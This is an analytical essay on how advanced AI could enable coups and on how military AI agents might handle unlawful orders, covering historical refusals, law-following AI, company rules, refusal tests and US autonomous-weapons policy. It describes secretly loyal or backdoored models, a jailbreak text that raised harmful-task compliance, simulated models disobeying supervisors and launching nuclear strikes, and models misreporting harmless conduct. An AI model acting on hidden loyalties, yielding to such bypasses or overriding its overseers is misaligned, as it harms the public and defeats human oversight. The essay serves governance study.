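Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the fullest version of the worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize a state, including an established democracy, with AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. They identify three risk factors.

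Military AI could be openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. This could happen without a plot, and Davidson told AXRP that under current law it might be entirely legal to program such robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

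Hidden loyalty is harder to guard against. An AI system could appear to serve the army or a ministry while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is a senior executive at an AI company, although an official or a foreign government could also do it. The loyalty could spread if the compromised system helped to build its successors. In 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a sophisticated loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, but researchers had already trained models to conceal their aims in simple demonstrations.

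A few people might also gain exclusive access to the most capable AI, which would be dangerous even if the army had automated nothing. They could use it to outmanoeuvre courts and rivals who had weaker systems, or to do work that once required staff who might have reported it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a company could also gradually gain power without anyone intending it, if a government came to depend on its models for critical operations.

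Each factor weakens refusal in a different way. With open loyalty, a leader can fill jobs with AI systems that won't refuse him. With hidden loyalty, an inspector's count is wrong because it includes systems that only appear to be safeguards. With exclusive access, a leader can do without some people and has an advantage over those who resist. Proposed remedies include sharing access more widely and having several people approve orders.

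### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order needs all of *n* people, and each independently refuses with probability 0.05. The order goes through with probability 0.95^*n*, which is about 36% for twenty people and about 86% for three. The 5% is made up, and real people would refuse some orders far more often than others. But the example shows how a small chance of refusal adds up over many people, and how much of that protection is lost when an order needs only a few.

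Now suppose that copies of one model do all *n* jobs, with the same instructions and the same information. If they all make the same choice, again with a 5% chance of refusing, the order goes through 95% of the time whether there are three copies or three thousand. Real copies won't match perfectly, because they see different parts of the task and their outputs vary somewhat at random, but their choices are still much closer to one decision than to thousands of separate ones.

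Most armed forces will have a mix of people and software. If three of the twenty people remain and one model does the other seventeen jobs, there are four independent decisions. With a 5% chance of refusal at each, the order is carried out about 81% of the time. To give as much protection as the seventeen people it replaced, the model would have to refuse this kind of order about 58% of the time (1 − 0.95^17).

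The example flatters people in two respects:

- **People influence one another.** Suppose that half the time nobody sees anything wrong with the order, and that the other half of the time each person refuses with probability 0.10. The average is still 5%, but the order now gets past twenty people about 56% of the time instead of 36%.
- **A leader can often work around someone who refuses.** If the order needs only eighteen of the twenty people, and each refuses independently as before, it goes through about 92% of the time.

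Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson draws on, argues that soldiers facing a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side. The plotters' main task is therefore to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they seize radio stations. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in the confusion, the 10% could be enough. That 90% could include systems designed to stay passive in a constitutional crisis, which would refuse to join the coup but do nothing to stop it.

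Adding people who can refuse an order also makes it more likely that a lawful order will fail. If each of twenty people mistakenly refuses a lawful order 1% of the time, nearly one lawful order in five fails. The aim should therefore be to have people who can recognise a clearly unlawful order, rather than as many people as possible who can refuse.

### Petrov in 1983 and Moscow in 1991

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, who was responsible for passing such warnings to his superiors, judged this one to be a false alarm and reported it as such. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, not missiles. They say his decision can count as disobedience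 because procedure required him to notify the leadership.

Petrov declined to pass on a warning; he did not refuse an order to launch, as people sometimes say. The leaders above him would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and nobody can know what they would have done. His case is a reminder that people who handle information, not only those who handle weapons, can stop a disaster. Petrov later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. If software had combined the satellite data with other reports and sent the leadership a single confident assessment, nobody in his position would have had the chance to question that number.

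The Moscow coup of August 1991 is closer to the situation in the arithmetic. The plotters included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, to his holiday residence in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, stood on a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced them, and a large crowd gathered to protect the building. The plotters prepared to storm it on the night of 20 August, but the assault never happened, and the defence minister withdrew the troops the next day.

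Soldiers therefore obeyed the order to drive into the city, and most of the resistance came at the next step. Officers of Alpha, a KGB special unit, said afterwards that they had refused to attack the parliament, and some senior commanders stalled or sided with Yeltsin. The officers' accounts call for some caution, because they gave them after the coup had failed, when they had good reason to say they had resisted, and accounts differ on whether anyone gave a final order to attack. Still, the plotters held most of the top posts and lost within three days, which is hard to explain unless they doubted that their forces would fight. Singh's theory fits the case well, because Yeltsin's public defiance made it obvious that the plotters had not yet won.

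### Seoul in 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers were gathering to vote it down. Within two and a half hours, they had passed a resolution demanding an end to martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* credits lawmakers and citizens with barricading the entrances against the troops. Many people also credit soldiers who disobeyed, but what those soldiers refused to do is less clear than early accounts suggested.

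The clearest refusal came from Col. Kim Moon-sang, the operations chief of the Capital Defense Command, whose approval the troops' helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace. According to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, he turned down the first request at 22:46 and refused three times in all, because the crews did not clearly explain the purpose of the flights. He could refuse on that ground without deciding whether martial law was constitutional. The helicopters still reached the Assembly at 23:40, but his refusals delayed them and gave lawmakers time they needed.

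Col. Cho Sung-hyun's case is much less clear. He became famous for telling soldiers not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly, after his commander ordered him to bring out the lawmakers. Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* describes field commanders like him as stalling because they had a duty to obey but did not want to violate democratic principles. Cho received a medal in September 2025, but on 19 August 2026 a special prosecutor indicted him for playing an important part in an insurrection.

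The prosecutors say that Cho sent counter-terrorism troops to the Assembly, told them to enter the grounds and passed on an unlawful instruction to move the lawmakers out. Choi (2026), in *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담*, reports that he also allegedly kept ordering troops in after the lawmakers had voted to end martial law. According to Herald Business, he told units waiting at the bridge to leave their firearms and blank rounds in the vehicles and take their batons. That instruction could support either side, since it made deaths less likely but also suited a plan to drag people out by hand.

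Cho's lawyers say that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept the troops at the bridge to avoid a confrontation. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that an earlier special prosecutor judged his conduct passive or equivalent to a refusal and brought no charge. The indictment is only an accusation, and its account and the lawyers' could both be partly true, because an officer can pass on the first part of an order and stall on the rest.

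Even the order is disputed. According to The Korea Times (2025), Lt. Gen. Kwak Jong-geun, who led the Army Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon told him by telephone to drag out the people inside. The former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said he told commanders to bring out *yowon*, meaning personnel, and not *uiwon*, meaning lawmakers. Kwak repeated his account at Yoon's criminal trial in October 2025. Lee Jin-woo, who was Cho's commander, also testified that Yoon told him to drag lawmakers out, but withdrew that testimony in December 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *Ex-military commander recants testimony on Yoon's alleged order to arrest lawmakers* (2025).

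The evidence firmly supports a delay to the helicopters and a general reluctance among the troops, but it does not yet support the story of a colonel who simply refused. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* says that soldiers and police carried out the orders half-heartedly while some actively resisted. The half-heartedness may matter more for AI than any single refusal. People who dislike an order work slowly, ask for clarification and misplace things, without risking a charge of disobedience. An AI agent that accepts an order will normally carry it out at full speed, and software that checked only whether a flight had valid authorisation would probably have cleared the helicopters at once.

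### How much is human refusal worth?

People often obey orders that they should refuse. Arendt thought that the wish to submit to a strong leader was at least as common as the wish to rule. In Beijing in 1989, Maj. Gen. Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the army replaced him and the troops went in. In Seoul, the same prosecutors who indicted Cho charged the defence ministry's head of legal affairs with dereliction of duty, alleging that he failed to give the minister the legal advice the situation required.

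This objection means that each person on the list is a weaker check, and for some orders may be almost no check at all. Replacing them could still remove a restraint on leaders, who cannot be sure in advance who will obey and may not give the order because of that doubt. The doubt largely disappears if leaders can test an AI system privately and find out exactly which orders it accepts.

Another objection is that armies remain far from full automation. Predictions about this have a poor record. In 1969 Arendt repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones "completely obsolete" within a very few years. Forethought acknowledges that all three of its risk factors need AI much more advanced than anything available in April 2025. AI has since become much better at office work, but that does not mean machines will soon be able to replace an infantry battalion. *The AI Risk Spectrum*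 (2025) says that China and Russia have set 2028 to 2030 as targets for major military automation, although these targets do not show that it is likely by then.

The objection is a good reason not to expect a robot coup soon, but it is less reassuring about partial automation. Successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as other forces stayed out. Staff work is also easier to automate than fighting. Staff officers are among the few people who see a whole plan before it begins, so an army that kept all its combat troops could still lose many of the people best placed to object early.

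The most hopeful objection is that machines might refuse more reliably than people. A model has no career or family to protect and doesn't get tired or frightened. In its published constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The company says this applies even if the request comes from Anthropic. If a model refused nine out of ten clearly unlawful orders, three people and that model would let through only about 9% of them, far fewer than the twenty people in the example would.

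That would be a large improvement, and it is the main attraction of law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal orders. But the protection depends heavily on one design. Anthropic notes that Claude often has limited context, cannot always verify what people tell it, and may repeat the same error across many conversations. A leader who found wording that the model accepted, or who had someone retrain it, would get every copy to comply at once, whereas he would have to persuade or replace twenty people separately.

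A machine's disobedience could also be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which AI models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. They ask whether military AI that controls dangerous weapons can be allowed to disobey as Petrov did. If that is too risky, they say, one must ask whether anyone should build such systems. A more modest answer is to let the machine decline to act but never act without permission, and to keep people at the steps where a mistake would be irreversible.

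### Listing the veto points

A veto point is a person whose refusal would stop an order, at least for a while. An inspector can list the veto points in a particular system without knowing much about how its software works:

1. Choose one specific unlawful order that the system could help to carry out. "Misuse" is too vague to trace.
2. Follow the order from the leader's instruction to its final effect, and write down everyone who has to act. People who are only informed belong on a separate list, since they can report the order but not stop it.
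3. For each person who has to act, find out whether the order stops if they do nothing. Then check whether they would know what it was for, would have time to think, and could be bypassed by a superior.
4. Repeat the exercise with the AI in place. Enter each underlying model once, however many copies are running, and name the people who can change its instructions.

In a hypothetical case, a military that uses a single AI model for planning receives an order to fly troops to the country's legislature and close it.

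| Step | People who must act before AI | People who must act after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the orders | Four staff officers | One officer, who signs what the model drafts |
| Legal review | One lawyer | One lawyer, who reads the model's summary |
| Clearing the flights | One airspace controller | Nobody; software approves any valid request |
| Flying the troops | Six pilots | Six pilots |
| Closing the building | Eight squad leaders | Eight squad leaders |

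The total falls only from twenty to sixteen, but it includes pilots and squad leaders, whom a commander may be able to replace if they refuse and who may learn the purpose of the flight only when they land. If the inspector excludes them, the number of people who can stop the order early falls from six to two. With the same 5% chance of refusal, the order gets past the early steps about 90% of the time instead of 74%. The officer and the lawyer also rely on the model's account of the plan. If that account omits the purpose of the operation, they may both miss the problem, and they would then protect the legislature little better than one person would.

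The model belongs on the list only if somebody has tested whether it refuses orders of this kind. Whoever can change its instructions also belongs there, because that person might block the order or quietly remove the model's ability to block it. In this example, the easiest fix is to restore the airspace controller, with a rule that no flight leaves until he has approved it. The rule matters as much as the job, because if the software cleared flights automatically whenever he failed to answer within five minutes, he would still have the job but his questions would no longer delay anything. A routine software update could introduce such a time limit, so the inspector should repeat the count whenever the settings change.

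## Deciding what an AI system does with an unlawful order

A military AI agent can help stop an unlawful order only if its makers have decided beforehand how it will respond to one. The four main options are for the agent to obey anyone with authority to use it, refuse, refuse and tell someone, or wait for a second authority to confirm the order.

An obedient agent is the easiest to build and fits military habit. It checks who is giving the order and then carries it out. Whoever controls the login controls the agent, which normally means the chain of command but could also mean someone who stole the credentials. This design offers no protection against a leader who intends to break the law.

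Refusal gives some of that power to the people who write the refusal rules, and to anyone who can change them later. Refusal fails if the agent turns down lawful orders or if a user finds wording that gets past it. If the agent refuses without telling anyone, the user can also keep trying. A leader's aide could try fifty versions of an order until one worked, and nobody else would know about the earlier refusals.

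Reporting solves that problem and gives power to whoever reads the reports. Little changes if the reader is an official the leader can dismiss. If the reports go to Congress or a court, a false alarm may expose a lawful secret operation.

Waiting for confirmation divides power between the person who gives the order and the person who confirms it. It is too slow for some operations, and it has little value if the second person approves everything.

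### The case for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for refusal. It argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are just as loyal but treat the law as one more risk to manage. A henchman would often obey the law, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. But it would break the law whenever that helped its boss and the risk seemed worth taking.

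Most AI safety research aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system reliably does what its user wants. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Even a perfectly aligned agent would break the law if its user wanted it to, so O'Keefe and colleagues think that developers must separately design agents to obey the law.

They consider this most urgent in government, because the law restrains officials partly through the consequences they may face afterwards. They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, but not an AI warden, because the statute applies only to a "person". Suing the staff would not help either, since the AI deceived them, and in some states he could not sue the state.

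Their military example is set in 2032. A president who is losing an election has AI advisers that can pass her orders directly to the forces, an arrangement meant for crises in which she cannot reach the defence secretary. She uses one of them to order a team of AI cyber agents to secretly assassinate her opponent. The order breaks the criminal law and the law of war, whether or not anyone could prosecute her for giving it. Human officers might well refuse it, but AI henchmen would have no reason of their own to refuse.

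O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the agents should follow the law rather than a broader set of ethical values. They point to 2024, when Google's Gemini model produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and critics accused the company of imposing its politics. Elected legislatures make the law, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about what it means, none of which is true of a company's ethical views.

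Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each rule into code. Current models can read statutes and cases directly, which makes the idea more practical. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, since the Constitution and laws against murder matter more than laws against jaywalking. For sensitive government work, they would require an agent to reach a minimum score on a law-following test before deployment. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that the test must cover what the agent does when told to break the law.

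More than forty scholars discussed the idea at Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about whether lawsuits could make private companies' AI agents obey the law, but few doubted that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents. That seems right, and it is the best reason to start with government.

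The scholars were less comfortable with the proposal to give AI agents legal duties without legal rights. Some thought it would draw attention away from developers, and others thought a fair hearing would require some rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spain's entities without legal personality. A defence ministry can refuse to buy an agent that fails the test before anyone decides what kind of legal actor the agent is.

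### Machines that check orders

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, worked out in 2021 how a military machine might examine an order. Commanders must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and the two lawyers argue that this duty will eventually require them to use AI to question human decisions. Their machine would proceed in stages:

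1. It authenticates the order.
2. It checks whether the target is a military one, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions.
3. It compares the order with treaties, the customs of war and the country's own military manuals, and looks for signs of motives such as revenge.
4. It either lets the order proceed, repeating the checks as circumstances change, or refuses.

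One classification divides refusal into three strengths. In passive refusal, the machine tells the commander about the problem and lets him give a similar order again. In active refusal, it rejects the order but will still consider similar ones. In preventative refusal, it rejects the order and puts safeguards in place against similar ones. These differ greatly in how much power they take from the commander. Passive refusal is little more than a warning, whereas a machine that used preventative refusal by mistake could lock a commander out of his own weapons during a battle.

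The checks could be useful even to a commander who intends to obey the law. In one of Grimal and Pollard's scenarios, a fighter pilot decides to shoot down an enemy aircraft, and the machine has information about friendly troops or civilians on the ground that the pilot has not seen. They compare the machine's check to the anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's errors. The comparison is apt but less reassuring than they intend, because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019.

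A machine of this kind would also follow its owner's national rules, so two allies could buy the same model and set it to refuse different orders. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war was illegal, and an American court would not hear that defence. Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted a German major in 2005, on grounds of freedom of conscience, after he refused to work on a software project that might have supported the same war.

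Lawfare notes that a weapon could also endanger allied soldiers who rely on it if it wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target. The law often gives a machine little basis for calculating whether an attack is lawful, since a German statement on proportionality says that "no abstract calculations" are possible, and many states consider it largely impossible to define when a civilian's conduct makes him a lawful target.

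When unlawful orders are rare, most of an agent's refusals can be mistakes even if it seldom refuses a lawful order. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent receives 100,000 orders, of which one in a thousand is unlawful, and that it refuses 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would then make 95 correct refusals and 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of its refusals would be errors. A commander who saw this would soon want the feature switched off. If the agent instead paused and asked a person to decide, that person would have to review about one order in ninety. A headquarters could probably manage that for planning but not for air defence.

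### What a perfectly lawful machine would lack

Better engineering might reduce the errors, but some critics object even to a machine that makes none. Holland Michel argues in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that preventing a person from breaking the law is different from enabling him to follow it. A commander whose weapon blocks every illegal strike may appear to comply with the law, but he can no longer choose to comply. Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing", neither obeying the law nor breaking it.

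This objection matters less for a president's unlawful order, because he made his choice when he gave it, and a court could still treat the attempt as evidence. The objection is stronger in everyday targeting. An officer who expects the machine to catch illegal strikes has less reason to look for them himself, and he will be out of practice when the machine misses one.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law of war better than people do. They point out that this law permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but does not require them to. A soldier may hold his fire because the enemy looks about sixteen, or is half asleep, or for no reason he could explain. A machine that follows the law perfectly would always use as much force as the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to hold back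 as part of human dignity, so they want meaningful human control over such weapons.

Programmers could build in some restraint by making the system's rules stricter than the law. That would save some lives, but the policy would be set in advance for every case, whereas the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky describe includes unplanned mercy. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the broader set of arguments that oppose these weapons because they are not human, including the claim that machines fail because they cannot feel compassion. Soldiers' freedom does not guarantee kindness, since soldiers who can show mercy can also act out of hatred or panic.

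Shany and Shereshevsky's point matters beyond the battlefield because many of the worst things a leader could do with an army may be lawful, or nearly so. The half-hearted soldiers in Seoul did not all need to decide whether their orders were constitutional before they slowed down. A law-following agent would not hesitate to carry out an order that was ugly but legal. That is a good reason to keep people at the steps where an operation affects civilians, even if the agent's legal judgement is excellent.

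### One order, four designs

An AI agent that runs a military cyber unit might receive an authentic order to cut off a building's telephones and internet connection until morning. In one version, the building is the national legislature, which is about to vote on ending the president's emergency powers, and the order's stated purpose is to prevent the vote. In the other, the building is the headquarters of an opposition party. Intelligence analysts believe that foreign hackers are using the party's servers to attack the power grid, but the party denies it. A government legal opinion calls the operation lawful self-defence.

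| Design | Legislature, to prevent a vote | Party headquarters, on disputed intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The lines go dead within seconds. | The lines go dead. If the analysts were wrong, a court may find out months later. |
| Refuse | The lines stay up unless the user finds another way to cut them. | The lines stay up. If the analysts were right, the attack on the grid continues. |
| Refuse and report | The lines stay up, and legislators may hear of the attempt before the vote. | The lines stay up, and a leaked report could warn the hackers. |
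| Wait for confirmation | The lines stay up until somebody else decides. | A second official questions the analysts and then decides. |

An AI agent should refuse and report a plainly unlawful order, because holding it for review would give the president time to find someone who will confirm it. If the order's lawfulness depends on disputed facts, the agent should hold it for a second authority. The agent can't inspect the party's servers or judge whether an informant is lying, so a flat refusal would put its guess in place of the government's decision. This roughly follows the line the law already draws for soldiers.

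A president who wanted to silence the legislature could make a plainly unlawful order look as if it might be lawful by claiming that hackers were in the legislature's servers. An order against a legislature, a court, an election authority or a news organisation should therefore always go to a second authority outside the executive, whatever its stated justification. If there are hackers, that authority can examine the evidence and approve a narrower operation, such as disconnecting one machine.

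### When the government's lawyers have approved

An AI agent needs some way to determine what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it reason directly from legal texts, but they worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, which ties it to an existing human authority. The prediction would have to be about the law alone, because an agent that also counted on a bribed judge or a presidential pardon would be treating lawbreaking as a risk to manage, as a henchman does.

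Predicting how a court would rule works badly for the orders that matter most here, because many of the rules that bind a president never come before a judge. Within the executive branch, the President's interpretation of the law is binding, and in practice it usually comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute requiring AI agents to refuse some orders would intrude on the President's authority to interpret the law, but leave the question open.

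If government lawyers' opinions bound the agent, a leader would need only one cooperative lawyer to make any order acceptable. Justice Department lawyers supported the boat strikes, which most outside specialists thought illegal. An agent that deferred to the department would have carried them out. If the agent instead had to predict how courts would rule, it would have had no ruling to rely on and might have concluded that judges would decline to decide.

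It makes more sense for an AI agent to treat a legal opinion that an order is lawful as a reason to ask someone else. If the law is genuinely in dispute, a written opinion should lead the agent to wait instead of refusing, so that officials with a stake in the answer don't decide alone. A secret opinion, or one written after the fact, should not have that effect, and no opinion should lead an agent to do something manifestly unlawful.

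If courts have the final word, a single judge's mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the government overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. That would be slower, but it would make it harder for either side to pick a friendly judge.

### Company rules

For now, AI companies write most of these rules. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude flatly forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. For less extreme cases, it directs Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections and the press, and is acting openly.

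Claude may object, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, but it may not use deception or sabotage. Anthropic also asks it, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because the company does not yet trust Claude's judgement on this. Claude is therefore designed to refuse an unlawful order, and to report it only where someone has authorised a channel for doing so. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general models but does not fully cover some specialised ones, so a defence ministry should find out which kind it is getting.

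OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells the company's models not to engage in illegal activity. It also sets out a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then those of businesses that build on its models, and then the user's. A general's instructions to a model would therefore rank below OpenAI's rules.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revision to guide development from 2027. Human control is a good principle for dealing with a machine that misbehaves, but it does not settle what to do about an unlawful order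 unless the code also specifies whose control prevails when a commander's order conflicts with a statute.

Anthropic and Microsoft both want their models to accept shutdown, so a leader can switch off a model that refuses an order and try another. The companies are right to accept this weakness, because a model that resisted its owners whenever it thought they were breaking the law would be far more dangerous when it was wrong. It is therefore important that someone outside the leader's office learns that he replaced the model, and when.

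### Testing whether models refuse

Published tests give reason to doubt that an AI system will follow a written rule under pressure. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) gave models 110 harmful tasks, such as fraud and hacking, to carry out with simulated software tools, and scored how much of each task they completed. Mistral Large 2 scored about 82%, GPT-4o about 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 14%. Adding a simple, widely applicable piece of text designed to defeat refusals raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to about 69%.

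In experiments reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants instructed either a person or a language model to do tasks in which cheating paid. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Anyone who hopes that software will refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers therefore needs evidence for each model.

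An AI system that reports wrongdoing may also report harmless conduct, and an inspector general who received many such reports would soon stop reading them. In 2025, Anthropic used its auditing tool, Petri, to test 14 models in 111 scenarios. It also looked at how models behaved when they came across apparent wrongdoing in an invented organisation, and some tried to report conduct that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

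Models can also disobey when they should not. Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 nuclear-strike simulations across 12 models and found that stronger reasoning often made the risk worse.

These experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. They also mostly concern ordinary crime and cheating, whereas the case that matters here is an authentic military order with a legal opinion attached. A useful test would include:

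- pairs of orders that are identical except for the fact that makes one of them unlawful, so that testers can count wrong refusals as well as wrong obedience;
- unlawful orders with a false emergency or a persuasive but bad legal opinion;
- unlawful plans that testers split into harmless-looking pieces and give to separate copies of the model;
- the model exactly as the military will use it, with the same instructions and tools.

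The number of trials matters too. If a model refuses an unlawful order in all of *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is about 10% for 30 trials and 1% for 300. This limit applies only to orders like the ones tested, and a determined user will look for orders that differ from them.

### Engineers and elected leaders

A serious objection to refusal rules is that they can appear to transfer power from an elected president to unelected engineers at an AI company. If a company decides which orders its model will refuse, and the armed forces depend on that model, the company has a say in military operations that no voter gave it. The engineers' good intentions don't resolve this problem, since generals who obstruct presidents usually believe they mean well too.

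Even if the model obeyed every order, engineers would still decide how it recognises an authorised user, how it interprets a vague instruction and what it does when two commanders disagree. The choice is therefore about who writes the rules and whether anyone else can read them. On this point law-following AI has its main advantage over a company's own ethical code, because a machine that refuses a president's order to commit murder takes away no power that the voters gave him.

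The advantage disappears if the company also decides what the law means. Several measures would make the rules publicly accountable:

- **A legislature sets the list.** Congress could specify by statute a short list of orders that any government agent must refuse, and another of orders that need a second authority. The company would build what the statute required and could not quietly add to it for military users.
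- **The rules are public and the test questions are not.** Citizens need to know what the agent will refuse. Publishing the exact tests would help people to pass them without fixing the model.
- **Outsiders run the tests.** They would repeat them after every update, because retraining can remove a refusal without anyone intending it.
- **Every override has a name on it.** An official who believes that the agent has wrongly refused should be able to apply to the second authority, in writing, with a copy to the relevant committee of Congress. In an emergency the copy could follow within days.
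- **Changes leave a record.** An inspector should be able to see who altered the rules or replaced the model, and what orders came shortly before and after.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that testing agents first could slow the government's adoption of AI, and they consider this perhaps the most significant objection. Limiting the strictest rules to agents that can use force, conduct surveillance or give orders to people would reduce the delay. An agent that schedules lorry repairs does not need the same scrutiny unless someone connects it to a system that moves troops.

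A president whose party controls Congress could still have the list changed, but he would have to persuade a majority to do it in public and before he gave the order.

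## Writing the rules for autonomous and nuclear weapons

The main US rules on autonomous weapons lack that protection because the Defense Department wrote them for itself, in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the department's current leaders can replace it without a vote in Congress. In 2026 members of Congress tried to put some of these rules into law and to ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons.

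### Which weapons need senior approval

The Congressional Research Service notes that international talks have produced no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The directive has its own definition, which depends on whether a human operator or the weapon picks the target. If the operator has picked an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular flotilla of ships, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and controls when it fires. A missile that an officer fires at a tank formation he has located is therefore semi-autonomous. If he sends the same missile to search a valley for any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, even if he can watch it and call it off.

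Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. Autonomous ones do, except for three uses:

- defending bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people on board against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, provided that a person supervises and the weapon selects only equipment (an incoming missile, for instance) as its target;
- defending deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, on the same two conditions;
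- using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example to disable its electronics.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing, purchasing and legal review. Officials should document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. An inspector should ask for that document early, because a weapon wrongly classified as exempt skips the senior review entirely. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only if a military service or agency asks.

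The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon system. An AI agent that cut off a legislature's telephones would be excluded as a cyber capability. Software that proposes targets for a human to approve is probably excluded too. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in itself. That would close a large gap, since such software can shape thousands of strikes. The directive does have testing rules for AI inside weapons, but not for AI that only advises, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI.

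### Two approvals and a waiver

A weapon that needs senior review goes through these steps:

1. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will keep to limits of time and area, and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
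2. Engineers build and test the weapon.
3. Before fielding, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the research under secretary. This time they look at results: whether operators have shown that they can control the weapon, whether it performed reliably in realistic conditions, and whether engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. They also need a completed legal review.
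4. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon monitors it. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits, the weapon needs both approvals again.

The tests must include an adaptive enemy, attempts to break in through the network, and a search for behaviour that nobody designed. Later software changes need further tests to confirm that the safety features still work. The directive leaves the research under secretary to set the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, which gives wide discretion to whoever decides what is acceptable.

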